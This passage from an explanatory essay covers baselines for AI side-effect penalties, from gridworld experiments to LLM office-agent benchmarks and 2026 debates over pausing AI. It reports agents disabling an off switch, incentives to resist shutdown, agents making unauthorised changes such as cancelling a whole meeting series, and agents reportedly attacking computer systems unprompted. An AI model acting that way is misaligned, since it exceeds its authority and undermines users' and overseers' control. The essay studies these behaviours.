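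Each baseline depends on an assumption about how the world comes to be in good order. The starting-state baseline assumes that it already was when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes under way at that time would put it in order. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep rearranging the world in response to the agent's actions. If a robot moves a table and the family then arranges the rest of the room around it, the new arrangement becomes the point of comparison.

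### What the agents did

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of these baselines and deviation measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. They used tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state and updates it by trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Its rate of random exploration fell to zero over the first 9,000 and stayed there. The results are averages over 20 random seeds, scaled so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour.

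The Sushi and Vase worlds are the two with conveyor belts. In the third, Box, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer path pushes it aside and leaves it movable.

| World | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Relative reachability and attainable utility interfere; unreachability does not | All behave well | All behave well |
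| Vase | All behave well | Most versions offset | All behave well |
| Box | Unreachability fails; the other two behave well | Unreachability fails; the other two behave well | Unreachability fails; the other two behave well |

The unreachability agent left the sushi alone, but its penalty was not the reason. Because the belt keeps moving, the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so its penalty was always at the maximum. A constant penalty does not favor any action over another, so the agent behaved much as it would have with no penalty. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi because both routes to the goal were equally long and it usually happened to take the harmless one.

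The exceptions to offsetting in the Vase world depended on the deviation measure. With unreachability and truncated relative reachability, the agent did not offset when γ was 1, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty. With discounting, even a reversible change carries a small penalty for the time it takes to undo, so the agent put the vase back. The agent also offset under every absolute version. With truncated attainable utility and discounting, it avoided offsetting in some runs, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to training that had not settled.

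Box tested the deviation measure. Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines, because moving the box in either direction prevents the agent from restoring the starting state exactly. Overall, the best combinations were relative reachability or attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and truncated, undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. The failures are more convincing because none of the eight weights prevented them. But the successes show only the best case, since a designer who could measure those preferences everywhere would hardly need an impact penalty.

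A baseline can solve one problem and leave another, as a fourth world shows. The agent could disable an off switch that would end the episode before it reached its goal. Every penalty kept it from doing so with the starting-state baseline. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility. It did not do so under the absolute versions, but under those it had broken the rescued vase. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline in this world.

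### Catching delayed effects

The stepwise baseline needs a correction, because an action's effects may appear only after the agent has taken several more. Suppose a vase stands on the floor. At step 1 the agent puts it on a conveyor belt, and at step 3 it falls off the end and breaks.

If an impact measure compares only present states, the agent never receives a penalty for breaking the vase. At step 1 the vase is intact, and the agent could still take it back. At step 2 the vase would be on the belt even if the agent had skipped only its second action. At step 3 the vase breaks, but it would also have broken if the agent had skipped only its third action.

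The remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from now on. At step 1 the program runs one rollout from the actual state, with the vase on the belt, and another from the state in which the agent left it on the floor. The vase breaks two steps into the first rollout and stays whole in the second, so the program penalizes the agent for the breakage as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

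Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single future step, which misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step and weight the kth step by (1 − γ) × γᵏ. If γ is 0.9, a permanent loss that begins two steps ahead counts 0.9² = 0.81 times as much as one that begins at once.

Rollouts need a model of the world and an assumption about what the agent does next. Lindner and colleagues think it is a mistake to assume the agent does nothing, because an agent considering a jump would then have to evaluate the jump as if it could not prepare to land. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy after the action, so that a sensible plan would count in the action's favor.

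### When undoing is the right thing to do

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline fails when the agent should clean up after itself. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, and the agent is penalized. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise baseline includes the breakage. Closing the door takes effort and doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. An absolute measure would even add a second penalty, because saving the vase is now a departure from what would happen by default. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly. If the agent had never acted, the door would have stayed shut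 and the vase intact, so closing the door brings the world back towards the baseline.

Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but only closing the door is desirable. Opening the door was a means of getting to the shop, and nobody wanted its effects, whereas rescuing the vase was the purpose of the task. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting and the stepwise baseline encourages neither, so neither baseline encourages only the desirable kind.

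Krakovna and colleagues proposed leaving the distinction to the task reward. Instead of paying the agent once for taking the vase off the belt, the designer would pay it for every step on which the vase is whole. Breaking the vase would then forfeit the pay. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to protect the finished task may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping it finished.
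- Some tasks have no point at which they are finished.
- An agent that goes on earning after it has done its job has a reason to resist being switched off.

They suggest using a causal graph, a map of which events cause which others. The agent could not undo the consequences of reaching its goal, but could undo its other effects. This requires a correct graph and a task with a definite goal, and they leave the general case open.

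Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency* that undoing a recent change, such as opening a door, is often useful and seldom very harmful, but undoing an old one can do severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it. They suggest that an agent could plan a fixed number of steps ahead and compare the whole plan with doing nothing from the plan's first step. Opening and closing the door would fit inside one plan, and changes from long ago would already be part of the plan's starting point. Offsetting could still occur within the plan, and the comparison could still miss effects that appear after the plan ends.

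### Rewarding future options

The door example comes from a paper that replaces the penalty used in earlier work with an extra reward. In its future-task method, the agent earns this reward for leaving the world in a state from which it could carry out other tasks. The agent doesn't know which task will come next, so it treats every possible goal state as equally likely. Breaking the vase reduces the reward because it rules out any task that involves putting flowers in the vase.

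On its own, the bonus encourages interference. Once a customer eats the sushi, the agent can't complete any later task that needs it, so the agent has a reason to take the sushi away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added an imaginary second agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the beginning. In a deterministic world, the bonus for a future task then depends on how many steps each agent needs to complete it. If the real agent needs n steps from the actual world and the imaginary one needs m steps from the baseline world, the bonus is proportional to γ raised to the larger of n and m.

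For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the task takes 3 steps from the baseline world. If the agent's actions mean the task now takes 5 steps, the bonus falls from 0.9³ = 0.73 to 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If they mean it takes only 1 step, the bonus stays at 0.73. If the task is impossible in the baseline world, as with a task that needs the eaten sushi, the bonus is zero whatever the agent does. The agent therefore loses some of the bonus if it makes the future worse than the baseline, but gets nothing extra for making it better.

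The same paper defines an incentive to interfere by considering an agent that receives only the bonus, with no task reward. The bonus creates this incentive if some policy would earn the agent more than the baseline policy would. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic worlds, where each action has only one possible result.

The experiments matched the proof. In Sushi, an agent without the baseline interfered once per episode on average, and an agent with it never did. When a neural network estimated the bonuses, as is necessary in larger worlds, the averages were 0.64 without the baseline and 0.05 with it. The baseline made no difference to side effects in the other worlds. In the hardest, where the agent had to collect three coins from among movable boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. The neural-network version caused 1.04 side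 effects per episode there, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

### When doing nothing does harm

Both inaction baselines treat doing nothing as harmless. Lindner and colleagues point out that this fails for an agent in continuous control of something, such as a car on a motorway. If the car is on a winding road, the stepwise baseline at every moment is a crash. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the agent would then not be penalized for spilling coffee over the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a worse possibility, in which the agent concludes that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action.

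Measuring inaction from the moment the agent started doesn't always help. If the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving, the inaction baseline is also a crash. Following the road would be a better default, but someone with expert knowledge has to specify a default for each kind of task.

A baseline can also be bad for someone even if the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues accept this, because they use the baseline policy to describe what happens by default and don't claim that the default is safe or good. Outcomes the agent didn't cause are not its side effects. This definition is reasonable for judging only what the agent has damaged, but it gives the agent no reason to help.

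Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built gridworlds based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. In one, the vat with the trapped person stood on the agent's shortest route. An agent with only a task reward smashed the vat to get past, accidentally freeing the person in 98.7% of episodes. When the researchers added a penalty for side effects, the agent left the vat intact and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. The rate rose to 99.8% when they also rewarded the agent for improving the trapped person's situation.

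### Chance and chaos

The gridworlds of 2018 were predictable enough that a single state could serve as the baseline. In a chaotic world, where tiny disturbances grow into large ones, an agent that crosses a room may alter next month's weather. The actual world will differ greatly from any single baseline history, so every action appears to have a large impact. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the agent will do nothing unless the designer lowers the weight on the impact penalty, and that lowering it far enough for the agent to act leaves too little protection against real harm. Better prediction makes this worse, because a more capable agent can foresee more of the irrelevant differences.

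Armstrong and Levinstein had already proposed comparing probabilities. Their baseline is the range of worlds that would be likely if nobody had ever successfully switched the AI on. To give that event a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. One form of their penalty is:

penalty = the largest value of |P(w | on) − P(w | off)| over all descriptions w of the world

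Each description records millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI only has to estimate these facts, and there are so many that it would be hard for the AI to gain great power without changing some of them.

In one of their examples, the AI serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who votes for Alice because of them, and Alice wins by that one vote. The effect is enormous, but nobody could have predicted its direction. If Alice's chance of winning was 50% with the AI off and is still 50% with it on, this effect adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI had rigged the election and raised her chance to 95%, the difference would be 45 percentage points.

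"Never switched on" differs slightly from "never acted", because the mere presence of an AI can change what people do. If the gas blocked the signal, the engineers would probably try again, so the baseline world might soon contain the AI after all. Any no-AI baseline for a civilisation has the same problem. Armstrong and Levinstein think the AI would have to disregard the engineers' further attempts. News that the AI had done anything at all could also affect economic policy and the later development of AI, so the AI might have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

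Their baseline can also fail to capture the combined effect of several systems. Suppose an asteroid is approaching Earth, and two AIs can each supply one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at it. Each AI measures its impact by assuming the other is switched off. Under that assumption the laser misses, so supplying a coordinate changes almost nothing. Both AIs therefore supply their coordinates, the laser hits, and the Earth survives. Armstrong and Levinstein offer this as a way to get useful work from low-impact systems, but also warn that a series of such systems might together have a large effect that none of them intended.

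Wainwright and Eckersley use a distribution of outcomes in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. The agent has to build or remove certain patterns of living cells without damaging others nearby. Some levels contain "spawners", which create new cells at random, so no single board state can represent what would have happened without the agent.

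To score a level, the program therefore runs the board without the agent for as long as the agent played, then collects the next 1,000 states. It also collects 1,000 states starting from where the agent stopped, and measures how far living cells would have to move to turn one average board into the other. Even two runs without the agent differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly generated cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so cutting it to 1% would take about 100,000 states. The method takes a lot of computation, and Wainwright and Eckersley intended it for testing agents, not training them.

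Averaging over possible worlds can hide an agent's effects, as Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with another vase. A person walks into the room and knocks the vase over 10% of the time. The agent should neither stop the person from knocking it over nor break it when the person doesn't. Suppose that over 100 visits, the agent prevents all 10 accidents and breaks the vase itself on 10 of the other 90 visits. The vase still breaks 10% of the time, so comparing probabilities shows no impact.

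Krakovna and colleagues would rather compare the agent's world with a single alternative in which every chance event turns out the same way. That comparison would catch both the prevented accidents and the deliberate breakages, but they see no practical way to make it outside a simulation, where the program can reuse the same random numbers. In a chaotic world, it would also bring back the problem that every action seems to have a large impact.

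### Language-model agents

Reachability and attainable utility measures have had little direct use outside small worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, a 2025 paper on regulating agents by their degree of autonomy, explains that these measures require an observable world state, but advanced agents work in open-ended settings that nobody can fully observe. An agent that sends email and edits files can still have side effects, but researchers now usually measure them in other ways. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that most of this work happens during evaluation rather than training.

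*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. After each run, a program replays all the agent's changes on the initial state and compares them with a list of what the user authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a recurring series. If the agent also cancels the whole series, the second cancellation counts as a side effect, even though the agent did what the user asked.

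The replay begins from the starting state, but the program judges each change by whether the task permits it. Only the agent alters the simulated office, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same, and there are no outside changes for the agent to interfere with. The agent gains nothing by offsetting an unauthorised change, because the program checks each change separately and keeps it on the list of violations even after the agent reverses it. The drawback is that somebody has to write down in advance what each task permits. If an agent had to open a door, for example, the permitted changes would have to include closing it.

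Across 11 language models, 15.2% of 2,211 runs included at least one unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Much of the total came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. Under the benchmark's rules, an agent given an ambiguous request may not change anything until it has asked for clarification, but the models made an unauthorised change in 38.8% of these runs. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs still went beyond it. These figures count breaches of permission regardless of harm, so a stray comment on an internal ticket counts as much as a message to the wrong customer.

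*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents by comparing each proposed action with a cautious one available in the same state, such as deferring to a human or doing nothing. This baseline closely resembles the older stepwise baseline.

Simulators have also made it practical to compare outcomes under the same chance events. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), agents run simulated businesses where decisions may take weeks to show their effects. The researchers replay a recorded run up to a chosen morning between day 60 and day 85, then run four continuations from that point. All four share the recorded run's history and future random draws. The baseline is another course of action rather than inaction, which suits a business because doing nothing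 for a month would be a poor default.

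## Choosing and specifying the comparison world

Every baseline that researchers devised for single agents has a counterpart for a civilisation. An evaluator can compare an AI future with the world of today, with the course humanity would have taken without ever building advanced AI, or with the course it would take if it built advanced AI later. The evaluator can also judge AI development one step at a time, by asking whether each advance leaves the future better than stopping just before it would.

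| Baseline for an agent | Counterpart for a civilisation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world on a chosen date, held fixed | Have things improved since then? |
| Inaction | The no-AI baseline | Is the future better than it would have been without advanced AI? |
| Inaction for a limited time | The delayed-AI baseline | Is it better to build advanced AI now than later? |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if development had stopped before the latest advance | Did the latest advance help? |

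### Comparing the future with today

Today's world is the easiest baseline to describe, because people can measure it. But the world would also change without advanced AI, and anyone who compares an AI future only with today counts those changes as effects of AI. Suppose an index of living standards stands at 100 in 2026 and reaches 200 by 2100 in the AI future. If the index would have reached 250 without advanced AI, the AI future is 50 points worse than the alternative, even though living standards have doubled. If war or a warming climate would have pulled the index down to 60, an AI future that ended at 80 would be 20 points better than the alternative, even though it would be worse than 2026.

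A fixed baseline can also reward interference, as it did for the agent that took sushi away from a customer. Suppose the speakers of a small language would freely give it up over three generations. If the value function counts living languages, losing this one lowers a future's score relative to 2026. An AI that ran the schools could raise the score by pressuring children to keep speaking the language.

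V covers a whole future, so scoring a frozen world requires choosing how long it lasts, and the longer it lasts, the higher it scores. If the frozen world lasts as long as the AI future, survival no longer affects the comparison. For example, an AI future worth 3 units a year that ends in extinction after a century scores 300, and it passes because a frozen century at 2 units a year scores only 200.

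The baseline's date matters too, because AI has already changed the world of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the leading AI developer Anthropic, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. He also describes a swarm of agents at a rival developer, OpenAI, that attacked computer systems without being asked to. According to Fortune (2026), export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials assessed its capabilities. All this is part of the normal state of the world under a 2026 baseline. It would count as change from a 2018 baseline, but so would the COVID-19 pandemic.

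A no-AI baseline also needs a date, because it has to branch off from actual history at some point. A baseline that branches off in 2010 contains no capable AI, while one that branches off in 2026 contains the models already in use but nothing more advanced to defend against their misuse. Bostrom lists being stuck at such a stage as a possible drawback of a pause, since the world would stay exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced. The later baseline may therefore be the worse world, and easier for an AI future to beat.

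### When the no-AI baseline is a low bar

Comparing an AI future with a no-AI baseline excludes improvements that would have happened anyway, but it is a weak test if humanity was heading for disaster. Suppose that without advanced AI there is a 70% chance of a collapse worth 5 and a 30% chance of a flourishing future worth 80. The baseline's expected value is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 80 = 27.5. An AI future worth 30 passes, although it is 20 points below the absolute threshold of 50. The car example had the same problem, because doing nothing led to a crash and almost any steering was better.

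Bostrom expects existential risk from other powerful technologies to grow even if nobody builds superintelligence. He replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

His reply is true of the people alive now, who will otherwise die of ageing and disease, but humanity could continue after they die. On a person-affecting view, an outcome's value depends on how it affects particular people. The no-AI baseline is then low even if civilisation flourishes for another million years, because nobody alive today would see more than the first century or so. On an impersonal view, the value in the future counts whoever enjoys it, so those million years make the baseline high. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the world without AI and still disagree about whether an AI future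 is better.

A low bar is reasonable if the disaster was coming and only AI could have prevented it. If humanity could have prevented it without AI, the AI future may pass only because nobody in the baseline tries to. Earlier AI may also have caused part of the danger, for example by helping more people to design pathogens. A baseline that branches off in 2026 includes that danger and gives later AI full credit for removing it, unlike one that branches off before capable AI existed.

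### The delay under debate in 2026

Much of the AI policy debate in 2026 is about when and how to build advanced AI, so a delayed-AI baseline often matches the real choice better than a no-AI baseline. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose an indefinite ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

A delayed-AI baseline can also be harder to beat. In a hypothetical case, the future is worth 40 points if humanity never builds advanced AI, 60 if it builds it now, and 75 if it builds it after ten more years of safety research. Building now is 20 points better than never building, but 15 points worse than waiting. Showing that building AI now is better than never building it therefore doesn't answer a critic who wants to wait ten years.

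People have proposed very different delays. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories want the ability to slow down later, which they say the world lacks. They do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

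In September, Amodei went further and called on companies to slow down, though not to halt training. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use the time for alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. By November his company had introduced some delays of its own, and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes these alongside his proposals for legislation.

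Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead.

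| Delay | Who slows down | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hold before a new model may help research the next one's capabilities | Anthropic | 14 days |
| Postponed start of the next main training run | Anthropic | At least 6 weeks |
| Proposed legal wait, to stop a model moving on to its own successor without human involvement | Companies covered by the law | 60–90 days |
| Extra time that Amodei hopes for | Leading developers together | A year or two |
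| Slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary | Probably the United States and China together | Many years |

A baseline of "two years' delay" is ambiguous unless it specifies who waits. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. If one company waits two years and its rivals do not, somebody else may build advanced AI on almost the same date, whereas if all of them wait, it arrives about two years later.

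The comparison also depends on which countries slow down. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His preferred baseline is therefore a world in which democracies slow down but stay ahead, whereas Lifland's is one in which the United States and China have reached a deal. An AI future could be better than a delay that gave China the lead, but worse than one that both countries observed.

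When the delay starts also matters. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By his argument, a year's delay in 2026 could achieve much more than one in 2023.

Bostrom similarly distinguishes waiting before AGI is technically ready from waiting after that point but before full deployment. During the second wait, researchers could test the actual system and perhaps use it to help with safety work. He therefore expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI becomes available, so two delays of the same length could produce different worlds depending on when they occur.

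A baseline can also keep the date of advanced AI the same and change how people build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. The risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. A future in which careless developers happened to succeed might be better than every no-AI baseline and still be worse than one in which careful developers had built the same systems at the same time.

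### Judging one step at a time

Developers will train one model after another, and regulators may be able to intervene at each stage, so there will be no single decision about whether advanced AI should exist. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a proposal from Amodei to set up checkpoints. A model that reached a certain level of capability could not advance further or enter use until its developer had produced evidence of specific safety properties.

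Suppose regulators at each checkpoint could also ask whether the next step would improve humanity's future. Let W(k) be the final value of the future if AI development continues for k steps and then stops. W(0) is the value if development stops before the first step, and W(n) is the value if all n steps go ahead. The contribution of step k is W(k) − W(k − 1). Adding up the contributions gives:

[W(1) − W(0)] + [W(2) − W(1)] + … + [W(n) − W(n − 1)] = W(n) − W(0)

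Every value between W(0) and W(n) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the values are 50, 58, 55 and 70, the contributions are +8, −3 and +15. They add up to +20, the difference between 70 and 50.

Adding up the correctly judged effects of each step therefore gives the same total as comparing the complete programme with stopping at the start. If no step makes the future worse, the programme as a whole cannot make it worse either. But a programme that does not make the future worse overall can still include a step that does. The middle step in this example loses 3 points but leads to one that gains 15. Regulators who blocked every harmful step would stop the programme at 58 points, so it would not reach 70.

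The sum works only if regulators count every loss, judge each step by its effect on the whole future, and begin with the first step, but in practice they may do none of these.

Regulators may tolerate small losses. Suppose they approve any step that lowers the future's value by no more than 2 points, perhaps because they cannot measure anything smaller. Ten steps that each lose 2 points would take the future from 100 to 80 without any step breaking the rule. Each step might transfer a few more public decisions from elected officials to AI systems, with too little effect on self-government for anyone to object. A limit on the total loss would stop this decline. If the limit were 5 points, regulators would approve two steps, bringing the value down to 96, and refuse the third.

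Regulators may also look only a short way ahead. If each step adds 3 points within five years, through better medicines and cheaper services, but later subtracts 10 as people lose the skills and institutions they need to govern themselves, its net contribution is −7. Over five steps, regulators who look five years ahead record a gain of 15 points when the full effect is a loss of 35. Inaction rollouts in impact measures address the same problem by simulating what happens after an action. Regulators may discover a faulty model during a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but they cannot observe in that time what the model will do to a political system over 30 years.

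Starting the comparison late can hide the largest change. If the successive values are 100, 60, 65 and 70, someone who starts at 60 sees two gains of 5 points each and concludes that AI is improving the future, although the value has fallen by 30 overall. If the values are 40, 80, 78 and 76, someone who starts at 80 sees two small losses and misses an overall gain of 36.

Measuring from a later step can still be the right way to make a decision. Once the future has fallen from 100 to 60, nobody can choose 100 any more, and continuing to 70 is better than stopping. But the later gains do not show that the programme was worthwhile, and a developer who caused the first loss should not get credit for the whole future because of those gains. Anyone judging AI development therefore has to state which step they are measuring from.

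### What would keep advanced AI away

"The world without advanced AI" could describe many different worlds. Specifying one requires explaining why nobody builds advanced AI, and the reason may have effects of its own. Two theories of counterfactuals help to identify these effects.

Lewis's theory points to the closest worlds without advanced AI, but "closest" has a special meaning, which a well-known test case illustrates. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Critics objected that a world in which he pressed it and the signal failed would look much more like ours. Lewis answered that the closest worlds match actual history exactly until shortly before the change, then depart from it through the smallest possible breach of the laws of nature. After that, events follow those laws, and rough similarity later on counts for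 little or nothing.

Small changes to history can delay advanced AI, but it is harder to find one that would prevent it for good. If two researchers had never met and so never written an influential paper, somebody else would probably have made their discovery a few years later. Armstrong and Levinstein faced the same problem, because engineers would try again if the AI failed to switch on. A comparison world that goes centuries without advanced AI therefore needs either a long series of coincidences or a lasting cause.

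Some events that could prevent advanced AI for a long time are terrible. A radar operator mistaking a flock of birds for missiles would be a very small departure from history, but it could start a nuclear war that destroys the industries that make computer chips. By Lewis's standard, the resulting world might be one of the closest worlds without advanced AI. Nearly every AI future would be better than that world, but few people who ask whether AI has been good for humanity mean to compare it with nuclear war.

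The computer scientist Judea Pearl offers a more controlled method. He represents the causes of an outcome as a network, with arrows running from causes to effects. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and removes the arrows that lead into it. The effects of the change spread along the remaining arrows, and everything that does not depend on that variable stays as it was.

Pearl's method distinguishes making something happen from learning that it has happened. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Likewise, if we learned that humanity had gone 1,000 years without advanced AI, we might suspect a war, a collapse or a worldwide dictatorship. But if we define the comparison world by intervening only to remove advanced AI, we have no reason to add any of these to it.

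The value of the comparison world depends on which variable the intervention changes. In an invented example, a worldwide ban prevents advanced AI but also requires surveillance, which reduces freedom. A world with neither advanced AI nor extra surveillance is worth 70 points, and the surveillance needed to enforce the ban lowers that value by 25 points.

| Intervention | Advanced AI | Extra surveillance | Value of baseline | Verdict on an AI future worth 60 |
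|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove advanced AI directly | No | No | 70 | Fail (−10) |
| Impose a ban | No | Yes | 45 | Pass (+15) |

Each baseline suits a different question. A world with AI directly removed is the better comparison for finding out what advanced AI has done to humanity. Anyone deciding whether to ban AI needs the baseline that includes the ban's side effects, because a government would have to use some means to remove it.

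Those side effects could be serious. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban to cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and push the future in a more totalitarian direction. He also lists other ways in which a pause could go wrong:

- Some countries might cheat through secret programmes, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict.
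- An exemption for national security might move AI work into the military, with less public oversight.
- Hardware and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended.
- A short pause might turn into a permanent ban.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and he accepts that calls for a pause could also do good, for example by attracting more money to safety research. His list therefore helps show what a specification should cover, but it does not show that a ban would be worse than building AI. Enforcement could also become harder over time. In the extreme case he describes, people could eventually run dangerous models on consumer hardware, which would make those models impossible to govern.

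### Four meanings of "without advanced AI"

The phrase can describe worlds in which advanced AI is impossible, banned, delayed or limited to narrow systems.

In a comparison world where advanced AI is impossible, every attempt to build it fails. This option comes closest to removing AI directly, and it needs no police or treaties to prevent development. But people would still react to the failures. Investors would lose money, and researchers would eventually move to other fields. The world would also need some strange fact to explain why machines could never match what human brains already do.

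A banned technology can still be built, so the baseline has to include enforcement and the chance that someone violates the ban. It also needs a starting date and a rule for existing models. If governments delete them, people lose whatever benefits they provide. If the models stay in use, the baseline includes both their benefits and their dangers.

A delay baseline must also specify when development resumes. The value of that world includes everything that happens after advanced AI arrives, so estimating it requires forecasting how well AI would go after the delay. A no-AI baseline avoids that forecast but requires estimating what humanity would do without advanced AI for the rest of its history.

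If the comparison world allows narrow AI, we have to decide where narrow AI ends. A system that designs drugs might count as narrow, but one that plans and runs its own research programme is harder to classify. The choice of boundary could change the baseline substantially. Bostrom thinks that specialised systems might produce an effective treatment for ageing without fully deploying AGI, which would greatly raise the no-AI baseline for people alive now. He also warns that AI just short of AGI could help people make new bioweapons, control vast swarms of drones or destabilise politics.

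The comparison world also needs a rule for technologies other than AI. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using genetic engineering to create a team of exceptionally intelligent people who could guide humanity safely towards superintelligence. A world with such people might develop very differently from one that had given up both advanced AI and enhanced humans.

A usable specification could describe a world where, from 1 January 2027, a 30-year rule bars developers everywhere from training a model more capable than the best one then in use. Existing models remain available, and specialised systems for medicine and engineering may improve. Governments enforce the rule by inspecting data centres, and they catch most violators. People may disagree about how such a world would turn out, but they would at least be estimating the same thing.

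### Soares's two worlds without superintelligence

Soares's forecasts show how much one added assumption can change the baseline. He considers a world where humans carry on indefinitely without advanced AI or a radical increase in human intelligence. He thinks this is so unlikely that, if he heard it had happened, he would infer that a permanent dictatorship had suppressed such technologies. To rule that out, he supposes that we live in a simulation whose operator keeps stopping us from using these technologies. In Pearl's terms, the operator intervenes directly on AI, so its absence is no longer evidence of a dictatorship.

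Soares uses the seven outcome classes to give odds for how such a world would turn out, in one version where aliens may eventually take over humanity's part of the universe and in another where they cannot.

| | Aliens may take over | Aliens cannot take over |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of Weak Utopia or better | 6 of 33 | 60 of 73 |
| Probability of Weak Utopia or better | About 18% | About 82% |
| Median outcome | Worse than Pretty Good | Better than Pretty Good |
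| Verdict on a Pretty Good AI future, compared with the median | Pass | Fail |

A universe of fairly happy lives, which counts as Pretty Good, therefore passes if aliens may take over and fails if they cannot. The AI future is the same in both cases, and humanity lacks superintelligence in both baselines.

The gap comes from Soares's guess that humans without superintelligence have only a 20% chance of keeping control of their part of the universe. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens overpower them and a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does. If the 82% figure also applies whenever humans keep control, those futures contribute 0.2 × 82 ≈ 16 of the 18 percentage points, and the takeover futures together contribute only about 2.

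On the same assumption, the verdict would change if the chance of keeping control rose from 20% to just over 60%. More than half of the futures without superintelligence would then reach Weak Utopia or better, and a Pretty Good AI future would fall below the median. The verdict could thus depend on how common aliens are, which has nothing to do with how well anyone builds AI.

If we remove advanced AI from history using either Lewis's or Pearl's method, any aliens that exist stay in the comparison world. Someone who shares Soares's views about aliens should therefore use the version of that world in which they may take over. His evidence for them is limited, though. He argues that humans appeared early in the history of the universe and takes this as weak to moderate evidence that intelligent life evolves easily. He also expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away.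 For a judgement that covers only the next thousand years, an alien takeover is probably unlikely enough to ignore.

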